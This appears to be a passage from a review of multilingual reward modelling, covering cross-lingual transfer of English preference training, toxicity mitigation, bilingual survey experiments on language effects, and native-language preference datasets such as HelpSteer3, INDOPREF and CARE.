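In every language, the English-trained models scored higher on average than those trained in the language itself, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. For Chinese, this lead comes entirely from the reasoning category, which consists of programming and mathematics problems. The Chinese-trained Llama model chose correctly on only 52.6 percent of these, little better than guessing, while the English-trained one reached 79.3 percent. Without that category, the Chinese-trained models would lead by an average of 2.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen, because the English-trained models did so badly on ordinary chat.

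Machine translation may have caused much of this failure. It can damage code and formulas, and Gureja and colleagues dropped some programming tasks from their benchmark for that reason. Only the non-English training data in this experiment had been translated, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of translation. A fairer test would also train a model on English data that had been translated into Korean and back. Wu and colleagues used such round trips to study their chatbots' training examples, but neither team did so for a reward model.

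Wu and colleagues' accuracy figures are a useful comparison because their raters judged summaries in each language directly. The same-language reward model was more accurate than the English one in four of five languages, including by 8.8 points in German and 6.7 in Turkish, even though it had fewer ratings to learn from. In Russian, the English model was more accurate by 0.6 points. The models and tasks differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that English preferences are better than translated ones, and not necessarily better than those collected directly in the target language.

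Hong and colleagues' comparison of translation and direct transfer can still guide a developer with no Hindi preference data, for whom these are the obvious options. They also used the reward models to train a chatbot. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. They then trained the Qwen model on these pairs with DPO. Using the English reward model raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. The English reward model did better than the target-language one in three of the four languages and equally well in Chinese, with a language model judging the answers.

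A reward model can transfer successfully to another language and still work less well there than in English. Hong and colleagues also tested ArmoRM, a publicly available classifier, which was right in 90.4 percent of English pairs, 80.1 percent of Spanish pairs and 69.6 percent of Chinese pairs.

### Training a chatbot on preferences in a few languages

Transfer can also happen in the chatbot. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, on 50,000 prompts that were either all in English or divided among five or 23 languages. The same Cohere reward model scored the answers in every case, so the experiment varied the chatbot's training languages but not the reward model's.

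GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with those of the original Aya 23 and could declare a tie. After English-only training, reinforcement learning produced 7.3 percentage points more wins than losses in the other 22 languages, and DPO produced 2.0 points more. After training in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, the margins in the other 18 languages were 19.4 points for reinforcement learning and 3.8 for DPO. Training in several languages therefore helped with languages left out of the training, mainly under reinforcement learning, where the chatbot learned from scores on new answers that it wrote during training. Cohere's reward model could presumably score those answers in all five languages, while a reward model trained in English might do so less well.

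In the preference pairs used for DPO, each non-English prompt had one answer that came directly from a multilingual model and one that was machine-translated from a different model's English answer. The reward model ranked the translation lower in 91 percent of cases. Dang and colleagues intended this pairing to steer the chatbot away from translationese, but as a result the labels reflect which answer was a translation nearly as much as which had better content.

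Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, studied toxicity, a narrower behaviour. They trained models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Before and after training, they gave the models prompts in 17 languages designed to provoke toxic text and sampled 25 continuations of each. mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8 percent of the prompts before training and 3.9 percent afterwards.

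The effect was smaller in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 went from 64.2 to 20.1 percent, and Aya 23 from 56.8 to 23.2. Li and colleagues think this is because they adjusted less than 2 percent of the parameters in these models but all of them in the smaller ones. The training also made the text somewhat less fluent by their measure, and less varied in the larger models.

Perspective API rated the toxicity, and its ratings are not comparable across languages. Comparing each language's scores before and after training is less affected by this problem. Speakers of each language still might not notice the same improvement that this one automatic tool measured, and Li and colleagues did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity remained. They cite earlier work in which training a chatbot to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly to other languages, so transfer may depend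 on the behaviour.

### What happens inside the models

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in mGPT's neurons, the units whose activity determines which words become more likely. They found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic English prompts and made toxic words more likely. Many of the words that a single neuron promoted had related meanings in several languages. For instance, one neuron promoted words about sex in English, Spanish, French, Russian and other languages.

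To check that these neurons contributed to toxic text, the researchers lowered their activity by hand. Average toxicity over the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. After DPO on English data, the same neurons were less active on prompts in all the languages. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism in one small model, because English training suppressed neurons that the model also used in other languages.

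Li and colleagues' results also suggest that transfer should be weaker in languages that mGPT represents less like English. They measured this similarity by checking how often they could use mGPT's internal representations to match a translated sentence to its English version. The more often this worked in a language, the more toxicity fell, with a correlation of 0.73. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. These languages also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so the similarity may partly reflect how well mGPT handled each language.

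Hong and colleagues explain the success of English reward models differently. They argue that a multilingual language model already represents many languages well, and that English preference training disturbs these representations least. To test this, they put the same passage in five languages into a model and recorded its final internal representation of each version as a list of numbers. Together, the five lists form a matrix. Its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅ in decreasing order, measure how strongly the lists extend in each of five independent directions. The researchers calculated the share of the largest:

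share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

The share would be 1 if all five representations were identical, and 0.2 if they were equally large and had nothing in common. English training changed the share least from its value in the original model. Korean training raised it most, which means the five representations became more alike. Non-English training changed the representations more in Llama than in Qwen, which broadly matches Llama's larger gains from English training.

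The two explanations, that similar representations help transfer and that representations should not be made too similar, can both be right if a model needs to recognise that a Hindi and an English sentence mean the same while keeping other information about each. Hong and colleagues compared only versions of the same passage, so their measure cannot show whether a model has learned to match translations or has lost the ability to distinguish texts in general. Their explanation also has the same confound as their accuracy results. Noisy translated data might disturb a model more than clean data in any language, so the measurements do not establish that English itself is special.

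### Newer training experiments

In *CROCO* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues used an English-trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to tune two chatbots, EuroLLM (9 billion parameters) and a version of Aya (3 billion). Each chatbot wrote 64 answers per prompt in English and six other European languages. They paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, then trained the chatbots on these pairs with DPO. They reasoned that, for DPO, the reward model only had to rank answers within a language. They also tested the reward model on M-RewardBench.

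Training on all the languages together brought only small gains on structured tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. EuroLLM's scores changed by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, depending on the language. On open questions, the generative judge Qwen3.6 preferred the tuned EuroLLM in every language, with win rates of 53.8 to 58.4 percent, and its win rates for the tuned Aya were somewhat higher. A second judge, Magistral, gave the tuned EuroLLM win rates of 51.1 to 56.9 percent but ranked the tuned Aya below the original in English and Danish. It is hard to know which judge to trust, because no people rated the answers. Qwen3.6 comes from the same family as the reward model's base model, so the two may favour similar answers, while Magistral is the weaker judge on M-RewardBench.

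The joint training data could pair answers in different languages, such as a chosen answer in German with a rejected one in French. In such a pair, an offset between the languages' scores does not cancel. Zhang and colleagues found that EuroLLM's average scores differed between languages by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a typical spread of about 6 within a language. This suggests that any offset is small, but the averages come from different answers in each language, so a difference in quality could have hidden a larger one. All the languages were European and used the Latin script.

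These mixed pairs also raise the question of which language the prompt should be in. The researchers tried the language of the chosen answer, the language of the rejected answer and a random choice among the seven. EuroLLM's scores then changed as follows:

| Test language | Prompt matches chosen answer | Random prompt language | Prompt matches rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
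| German | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

A likely reason for the general pattern is that a French prompt with a rejected French answer and a chosen German one teaches the chatbot not to reply in the user's language. Italian shows the reverse pattern, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of Italian tests and the high variation among them. The experiment shows that preference data can contain an unintended signal about language, even when the reward model has ranked the answers sensibly.

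Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, took the opposite approach and trained reward models on many languages. Their models are generative judges that reason in words before they give a verdict. The training set has 100,000 examples in 72 languages, with reasoning written by a larger model. Its predecessor, R3, used English examples only. Both start from the Qwen3 language models:

| Model | Training examples | RewardBench, English (%) | M-RewardBench, 23 languages (%) | MM-Eval, 18 languages (%) |
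|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | No extra training | 88.8 | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| R3 8B | 14,000, English | 88.8 | 85.9 | 80.0 |
| mR3 8B | 100,000, 72 languages | 90.5 | 88.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | No extra training | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| R3 14B | 4,000, English | 91.0 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| mR3 14B | 100,000, 72 languages | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 |

English training didn't raise accuracy on either multilingual test at either model size, and at 8 billion parameters it lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.9 points. Multilingual training raised accuracy at both sizes. Anugraha and colleagues credit the multilingual data, but mR3 also had at least seven times as many training examples as R3. The English-trained Skywork model, also built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 88.2 percent on M-RewardBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests, almost the same as mR3. A reward model trained on enough good English data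 can apparently match a multilingual one on a translated benchmark.

Anugraha and colleagues also varied the language in which the judge received its instructions and reasoned. All three versions of the training data contained the same cases, limited to those that the larger model had solved in every version. English instructions with English reasoning gave the best results, and instructions in the language of the answers with English reasoning came close. Accuracy was lowest when both instructions and reasoning were in the language of the answers, but it also improved most with training, enough to overtake the untrained model working in English. Native speakers of 12 languages rated the trained model's reasoning in their language well above the base model's for facts and logic, and several preferred it to reasoning in English because it captured nuance and culture better.

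### Values that come from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models, based on Llama or Gemma, to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends".

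Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma. An earlier study compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the language models' word probabilities before any reward training.

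To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also large between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text. Christian and colleagues suspect that this method also helps preserve the base model's original leanings.

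That complicates the advice from Hong and colleagues to preserve a base model's representations. Preserving them may keep the model's knowledge of Hindi, but also values that no annotator chose. If the base model has the same leaning in every language, the reward model could be consistent across languages for reasons unrelated to its preference data. If the base model associates Hindi with communion and English with agency, English preference training might leave that difference in place. Christian and colleagues used English prompts and word lists, so their results don't show whether the base model's leaning differs between languages.

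### Shared quality and contested values

Speakers of different languages would probably agree on most of the behaviours that transferred in these experiments, such as writing summaries that reflect their source, writing programs that run, and not answering a neutral request with abuse. Dang and colleagues tested their chatbot on translated instructions from a set whose creators had avoided cultural and geographic references. Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer on culture-specific tasks, but did not test this.

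Most of the measures would also have trouble detecting a difference in values. The RewardBench labels still reflect English preferences after translation. A language model judging the final answers may have learned much the same preferences as the reward model, and it may judge some languages poorly. Dang and colleagues report that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 87.3 percent of pairs over 23 languages. They present this as support for the reward model, but it also means a chatbot trained to score well with one will usually score well with the other. The human ratings in Wu and colleagues' study are more independent, and they include the weakest result for an English reward model, the 52.0 percent on Spanish dialogue.

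For the user who has lost a parent, transfer of this kind makes it plausible that an English-trained reward model would give high scores to clear, relevant and kind advice in Hindi. It does not settle whether the model should rank advice about rest and friends above religious comfort. Researchers could test this by asking Hindi speakers to compare answers to questions about grief, training one reward model on their choices and another on English speakers' choices, and checking which better predicts the choices of other Hindi speakers. If the English-trained model did as well on grief as on summaries, that would be evidence that contested preferences transfer too.

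## Experiments in which bilingual people answer in one language or the other

If Hindi speakers and English speakers preferred different advice on grief, the difference could come from the languages or from the people. Researchers can separate the two by asking bilinguals, who can judge the same answers in either language. If bilinguals preferred religious comfort in Hindi and advice about rest and friends in English, a reward model that matched them in both languages would have to choose differently in each. If their preferences stayed the same across languages, that would be a good reason to expect a reward model's to do so too.

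### Why researchers assign the language at random

Lee (2001), in *Language-of-Interview Effects and Latino Mass Opinion*, compared Spanish and English interviews from a survey of Latinos in the United States and found that the answers differed, sometimes markedly. But people interviewed in Spanish may differ from those interviewed in English in age, schooling or time spent in the country. Lee concluded that differences between the two groups did not fully explain the gap, although a researcher can adjust only for what the survey recorded.

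To isolate the effect of language, researchers recruit people who read both languages and randomly assign each person one version of the questionnaire. The two groups then have the same background and opinions on average, so any difference beyond chance comes from the language of the questionnaire. A comparison of two countries cannot isolate this effect, because their people differ in much more than language. Harzing's studies of students used random assignment within each country.

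The method does not isolate which feature of a language affects people's answers, because two versions of a questionnaire differ in grammar, in what their words bring to mind and in any translation errors. For many bilinguals, one of the two languages is also a foreign language they learned at school.

### Political opinions in Estonian and Russian

Estonian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", while Russian marks gender in nouns and past-tense verbs. In *Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality*, Pérez and Tavits predicted that people would support equality more when speaking a language that draws less attention to gender. They randomly assigned 1,200 people who spoke both languages to be interviewed in one or the other, and those interviewed in Estonian did express more liberal attitudes.

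Estonian speakers can use the present tense to talk about tomorrow, whereas Russian speakers have to distinguish the present from the future. In *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, Pérez and Tavits (2017) predicted that the future would feel closer to people interviewed in Estonian, making them more willing to support policies with costs now and benefits later. The interview results matched these predictions. The interview language made no difference to support for a policy with no obvious connection to time.

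A third set of experiments concerned minority languages, such as Russian in Estonia. *Language Heightens the Political Salience of Ethnic Divisions* (Pérez and Tavits, 2018) found that bilinguals interviewed in a minority language ranked ethnic relations as a more important issue and were more likely to identify the anti-minority party correctly.

Pérez and Tavits collected this work in a book, *Voicing Politics*. In a critique with the same title, Anderson (2025) accepts that switching the language changed the answers but rejects the explanation from grammar. He argues that Estonian and Russian can both express the future through aspect, the part of grammar that shows whether an action is complete, so it is wrong to call Estonian "futureless". He also objects to a question about the "most nationalist" party, because any Russian translation of "nationalist" suggests "anti-Russian". People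 who answered in Russian may therefore have been answering a different question.

The objection about "nationalist" is convincing for the question about parties, but it does not obviously explain why people also ranked ethnic relations higher. The evidence on whether language affects how people value the future is mixed. *Voicing Politics* relies mainly on one pair of languages, so a few unequal translations could greatly affect its results. *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior* reports an experiment with 12 language pairs, in which bilinguals tended to value future events less in the language that marks the future more distinctly, a pattern that a single bad translation could hardly cause. However, laboratory experiments that changed only the tense of the instructions have not found the significant effect on patience that one would expect if grammar were responsible.

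A later experiment shows how hard it is to predict the direction of such effects. In *Unexpected, but consistent and pre-registered*, Pérez, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 1,645 bilingual Latino adults about public health measures against COVID-19. They preregistered the prediction that support would be stronger in Spanish, which they associated with norms of helping others. Support was weaker in Spanish, regardless of which cultural norms the researchers had reminded participants of. A developer who adjusted a reward model based on the original theory would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

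### Health questionnaires

Answers to questions about one's own health should depend less on wording than opinions, which may be unusually sensitive to it. In *The English and Chinese language versions of the Short Form*, Fong, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used set of 12 health questions in Hong Kong. They randomly gave 1,013 bilingual adults, mostly students, the English or the Chinese version, so the two groups' average health should have been about the same. The researchers could therefore detect even a uniform shift between versions, which can look like a real difference between groups in the usual invariance tests.

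Fong and colleagues set a margin of three points, the smallest difference that matters clinically. They called a score equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lay within that margin. The table shows some of the results, with higher numbers meaning better health:

| Score | English average | Chinese average | Equivalent within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical summary | 50.9 | 51.8 | Yes |
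| Mental summary | 42.8 | 42.8 | Yes |
| Mental health scale | 61.8 | 62.8 | Yes |
| General health scale | 58.5 | 57.6 | Uncertain |
| Physical function scale | 87.6 | 93.5 | No |
| Social function scale | 70.6 | 81.0 | No |

The physical summary score differed significantly between the languages, but by too little to matter. The general health score did not differ significantly, but the data were too imprecise to rule out a difference of more than three points. A study of annotators would also need a margin for how large a difference matters, because failing to find a difference between languages is not evidence that there is none.

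The two versions were equivalent only on the two summary scores and one of the eight scales, although the paper's title calls them equivalent. The gap in social function, which is based on a single question, is about half a standard deviation. People who answered in Chinese scored higher on social function but lower on a scale about emotional problems, so differences in opposite directions probably cancelled out in the summary scores. Averages over a whole preference dataset could similarly hide differences on particular kinds of request.

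Another difficulty is that people do not always give the same answer twice, even in one language. In *What Happens When Individuals Answer Questionnaires in Two Different Languages*, Paz, Hermosa-Bosano and Evans (2021) dealt with this by having 109 bilinguals in Ecuador fill in two questionnaires twice, at least two weeks apart. They randomly assigned participants to four groups: English both times, Spanish both times, English then Spanish, or Spanish then English. The first two groups show how much answers change when the language stays the same.

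On a questionnaire about psychological distress, people who switched languages scored about 0.16 higher in Spanish than in English, whichever language came first. Among people who answered in the same language both times, scores changed by 0.11 in English and 0.03 in Spanish. These two groups had only 20 and 25 members, so the control is imprecise, but in a model fitted to all four groups, language had a significant effect on distress scores. It had no significant effect on scores from the other questionnaire, which was about well-being.

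Paz and colleagues describe the effect on distress as less than one point on a scale from 0 to 40. But their figures imply a standard deviation below 1, which is implausibly small for that scale and suggests that they used average scores from 0 to 4. In that case the effect is closer to two points out of 40, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is still modest but larger than they suggest.

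### Moral judgements in a foreign language

Most of these experiments compare one particular language with another. Psychologists have also asked whether people judge differently in any language that is foreign to them. They often use the footbridge dilemma, in which a train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path.

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, put this dilemma to 725 students. When they read it in their native language, 18 percent said they would push the man, compared with 44 percent in a foreign language. In a version where they could divert the train with a switch, killing one person instead of five, the figures were 81 and 80 percent. If students had simply answered more randomly in a foreign language, the share choosing to use the switch should have fallen towards 50 percent.

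The study included native speakers of both languages, so it can separate the effect of foreignness from that of English or Spanish. These are the shares who would push the man:

| Native language | Dilemma in Spanish | Dilemma in English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 19% | 47% |
| English | 40% | 18% |

On average, 43.5 percent of participants in the two foreign-language groups were willing to sacrifice one person for five, compared with 18.5 percent in the two native-language groups, a difference of 25 points. When the groups are averaged by language instead, the figures are 32.5 percent in English and 29.5 percent in Spanish, a difference of three points. If the researchers had tested only native Spanish speakers, they might have concluded that English makes people more willing to make this sacrifice.

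The usual effect is probably smaller than 25 points. Costa and colleagues gave each classroom a single language, so differences between classes could have contributed. In their first experiment, which randomised individuals, the share rose from 20 to 33 percent. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, enough to raise a share of 20 percent to about 30. For less direct harm and for everyday moral judgements, the effects were 0.11 and 0.12, neither reliably different from zero. *Beyond Trolleyology* cites another meta-analysis in which even the effect for direct harm was very small.

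The effect may also be weaker in more proficient speakers. In Costa and colleagues' second experiment, it was 32 points among less proficient students and 20 among more proficient ones. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura's 2022 meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found the same pattern, although other meta-analyses have not.

Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language provokes less emotion, which weakens the aversion to pushing someone. But Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found that emotions were weaker in both the footbridge and switch dilemmas, while judgements changed only in the footbridge dilemma. They propose instead that people have less access to social and moral norms in a foreign language. Neither explanation predicts a change in tasks that don't involve emotions or norms, and Mækelæ and Pfuhl (2019),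 in *Deliberate reasoning is not affected by language*, found none. Their 473 Norwegian and Dutch participants solved an average of 11.1 of 16 reasoning problems in their own language and 11.2 in English.

### What such a shift would do to a reward model

A developer might train a reward model on annotators' choices between an answer that recommends pushing the man and one that advises against it. If 82 percent chose the second answer, as in the native-language groups, the Bradley–Terry formula would score it 1.52 points higher than the first. At 56 percent, as in the foreign-language groups, the difference would be 0.24. Best-of-n selection between the two would return the second answer in both cases, but reinforcement learning would steer the chatbot towards it much less strongly when the difference was smaller. The change of language would reverse the order only for pairs on which native-language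 annotators were already more evenly divided.

Language can thus affect English preference data before the data is applied to another language. If InstructGPT's Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors judged breaches of norms more leniently in English than they would have in Tagalog or Bengali, the reward model learned that leniency. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) describes several studies in which people judged acts such as jumping a queue less harshly in a foreign language, though Zhu and colleagues found only a small average effect for everyday judgements, which is a reason for caution. It also describes a study in Hong Kong in which people trusted information about vaccines more in English than in Chinese. Annotators might similarly trust answers more when they are in English.

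Most participants in these experiments said what they themselves would do, whereas annotators judge other people's answers. Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, came closer to annotation by asking participants to judge someone else. They randomly assigned 103 native speakers of Chagga in Tanzania to hear, in either Chagga or their second language, Swahili, about a man who sacrifices one villager to save five from a stampede. On a 10-point scale, those who heard the story in Swahili rated him 1.15 points more moral and 0.99 points braver than those who heard it in Chagga.

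Nobody checked the translations independently, and the study included no native Swahili speakers, so it cannot show whether the effect came from using a foreign language or from Swahili itself. Participants also rated only men who made the sacrifice. They might have rated anyone higher in Swahili, including a man who refused, in which case the language raised the scores without changing which man they preferred. Asking participants to compare a man who made the sacrifice with one who refused would have settled this.

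### An experiment with bilingual annotators

Researchers could test preference labels directly by showing bilingual annotators pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair randomly assigned to Hindi or English. Half of the answers should be originally written in Hindi and half in English, so that the translated text is not always in the same language. Researchers should also randomise the language of the instructions separately, because an annotator who reads English instructions may judge Hindi answers differently.

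Each annotator would see some pairs again a few weeks later, in the same language or the other one. Researchers could then calculate:

effect of language = share of choices that change between languages − share that change on repetition in one language

If 27 percent of choices changed between languages and 19 percent changed when the question was repeated in the same language, language would account for eight points. A reward model would learn something different only if more of those changes went one way than the other. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer answer A in English. If equal numbers switched to A and to B in Hindi, the share preferring A would stay at 60 percent and the difference between the two answers' scores would stay at 0.41. If all eight points were switches from A to B, the share would fall to 52 percent and the score difference to 0.08.

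To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 52 percent on a single pair, researchers would need about 600 annotators per language, each judging the pair once. They would therefore do better to average over many pairs of the same kind. Existing experiments suggest that choices between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem should hardly differ between languages. Annotators may judge answers that break a moral norm more leniently in their weaker language, by up to about a third of a standard deviation. Preferences on political or religious questions could also differ, but the COVID-19 result makes the direction hard to predict.

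Ideally, the annotators would include native speakers of each language, as in Costa and colleagues' study. This is hard for Hindi and English because few native English speakers read Hindi well. Bilinguals may also differ from people who speak only one of the languages, so Paz and colleagues recommend testing monolingual groups too. Indians who read English fluently have usually had more schooling than those who read only Hindi, and their views on religious advice may not be typical.

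## Preferences collected from native speakers and tests of cultural judgement

Most of the benchmarks and training sets discussed so far started from English prompts and answers. Several newer datasets start from what people write and prefer in other languages, so they don't depend on English labels still being valid after translation. But the people who judged the answers differ a lot between datasets, which limits what the data can show.

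### How four projects collect preferences

The chip company Nvidia used professional annotators to build *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30 percent of these, and there is no Hindi or Arabic. The multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared before April 2023. Two different language models answered each prompt, and three to five annotators fluent in the language marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers but could not declare a tie. They had to justify each choice in English, whatever language the answers were in.

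*INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) is based on 522 Indonesian prompts. Native speakers wrote many of them from scratch and adapted others from teaching materials and articles. Five language models answered each prompt, and two groups of native speakers rated every answer for relevance and fluency. The researchers turned these ratings into 4,099 pairs. The two groups agreed very closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97 for relevance and 0.86 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, people with different values could agree on relevance and fluency, so the dataset is better evidence about good Indonesian than about Indonesian values. The researchers acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a narrow part of the population.

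Skywork-v2, a classifier from the same family as the English-trained model that did well on M-RewardBench, chose the answer that Indonesians preferred in 71.7 percent of pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 69.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 74.3 percent. English preference training can therefore carry over to native Indonesian judgements about as well as the abilities of large general models do. All three scores are well below the roughly 90 percent that good models reach on translated benchmarks, but the Indonesian pairs may be harder. Testing the models on an English dataset built in the same way would show whether the language makes a difference.

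The 3,490 questions in *CARE* concern Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, including customs, proverbs and things that locals take for granted. Many come from existing collections, which the researchers filtered by hand. Only 457 of the 14,210 Arabic questions in one collection were about culture. Questions on social norms and everyday habits were scarce, so native speakers wrote 646 more. Annotators then ranked the answers of nine language models by cultural appropriateness and rated them from 1 to 10.

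International students wrote these extra questions, looking for ideas in social media posts with phrases such as "culture shock". This is a good way to find customs that locals never think to mention, but it favours customs that surprise people who move abroad over those that people at home disagree about. The main panel consisted of two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers. Another nine people rated a sample of the answers and agreed closely with the panel. Only one of the nine was Arab, so agreement among three people is thin evidence about preferences across the Arab world.

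Even so, training on these ratings helped. After DPO on the best- and worst-rated answers, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on new questions rose from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10 in Chinese, from 3.30 to 3.86 in Arabic and from 2.63 to 3.11 in Japanese. Mistral 7B hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese. Training on the ratings also worked better than training on general preference datasets three to 17 times as large. But the general datasets covered different topics, so the advantage may come from the cultural questions rather than the native judges. Having outsiders rate the same answers would separate these two explanations.

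*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors enter any prompt, see two anonymous answers and vote for one. By February 2026 the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89 percent of the data in French. The prompts reflect what people want to know, which is an advantage over prompts written for a dataset. But visitors are unpaid volunteers who need no account, so little is known about who voted. Schools and universities use the site widely, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme, so the votes may increasingly reflect what French students prefer. Visitors also judge answers to their own prompts, so a difference between French and English votes could come from the questions.

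### Why HelpSteer3's multilingual judgements are so hedged

Annotators for HelpSteer3 scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The final scores cluster around −2 and +2 in the three English parts of the dataset, but around 0 in the multilingual part. This might suggest that speakers of other languages see less difference between answers.

A score of 0, however, means that the annotators all saw a slight difference but disagreed about which answer was better. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree best, discard the pair of answers if these scores still differ by more than two points, and round the average. Since no annotator can give a 0, the final score can be 0 only if the three scores are a mixture of −1 and +1. For example, −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0.

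Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the hedging. They first suggest that the company that supplied the English annotators may have trained them, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. This would be a response style in the survey researchers' sense. Their second suggestion is that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers differed less in quality. The parts of the dataset compare as follows, with an earlier English dataset from the same project in the last row:

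| Part | Source of prompts | Annotation company | Most common scores | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | WildChat | Scale AI | Near −2 and +2 | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | WildChat | Scale AI | Near −2 and +2 | 2.06 |
| Programming | ShareGPT | Scale AI | Near −2 and +2 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | ShareGPT | Translated | Near 0 | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2 (English) | ShareGPT | – | Near 0 | 1.72 |

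The HelpSteer2 row shows that English judgements can be just as hedged, so language need not explain the pattern. The programming row shows that ShareGPT prompts don't always lead to hedging, although programming questions may be harder than the rest. The data can't otherwise separate the explanations, because the multilingual part differs from the others in both language and annotation company. Nvidia could separate them by having both companies judge the same pairs and asking bilingual annotators to judge some pairs in English.

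The cause matters for training because Wang and colleagues leave out pairs with a score of 0 and use a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives strong preferences more weight. If one company's annotators choose scores near 0 out of habit, the languages they cover will have less influence on a reward model trained on the whole dataset.

Reward models trained on the two kinds of data also favoured different things. Wang and colleagues trained one model on the English parts and one on the multilingual part, then tested both on pairs with a correct and an incorrect answer. When both answers were short, the models were 84.6 and 84.7 percent accurate. When the incorrect answer was longer, the English-trained model's accuracy fell to 59.8 percent and the multilingual model's to 78.3 percent. The English-trained model did better on a second benchmark, and chatbots trained with it improved more.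 So judgements collected in one project, under similar guidelines, produced reward models that clearly differed in how they scored longer answers. Again, the cause could be the language, the company or the prompts.

### Holding country and prompt constant

The best-known international datasets don't compare languages within one country. PRISM, from 2024, records the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries, but only 1 percent of its comparisons are in a language other than English. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 percent of PRISM's participants came from the United States or Britain.

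Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, covers more languages. Zhang and colleagues collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66 percent of the comparisons are not in English. For each prompt, people chose among four answers. The researchers had found that independently sampled answers rarely differ in values, so they generally asked the model for a set of answers that "represent diverse values". In the example of the grieving user, people cannot choose religious comfort if every answer is secular. But apart from India, each country in the dataset largely corresponds to one language.

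The Community Alignment dataset provides a small piece of evidence about flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares how far its chosen and rejected answers agree with users' claims. In the English part, the chosen answer was the more agreeable one in 16.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7 percent. The split was similarly close across the whole dataset, so people writing in English don't seem to favour agreement unusually strongly. However, the overall figures include the English comparisons, which make up 29 percent of those analysed, and the other languages could still differ from each other.

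Zhang and colleagues' survey in the same five countries comes closer because each participant judged answers to 20 prompts from a shared set of 60 everyday prompts, professionally translated. The countries looked much alike on the dimensions of secular versus traditional values and self-expression versus survival, although people within each country disagreed widely.

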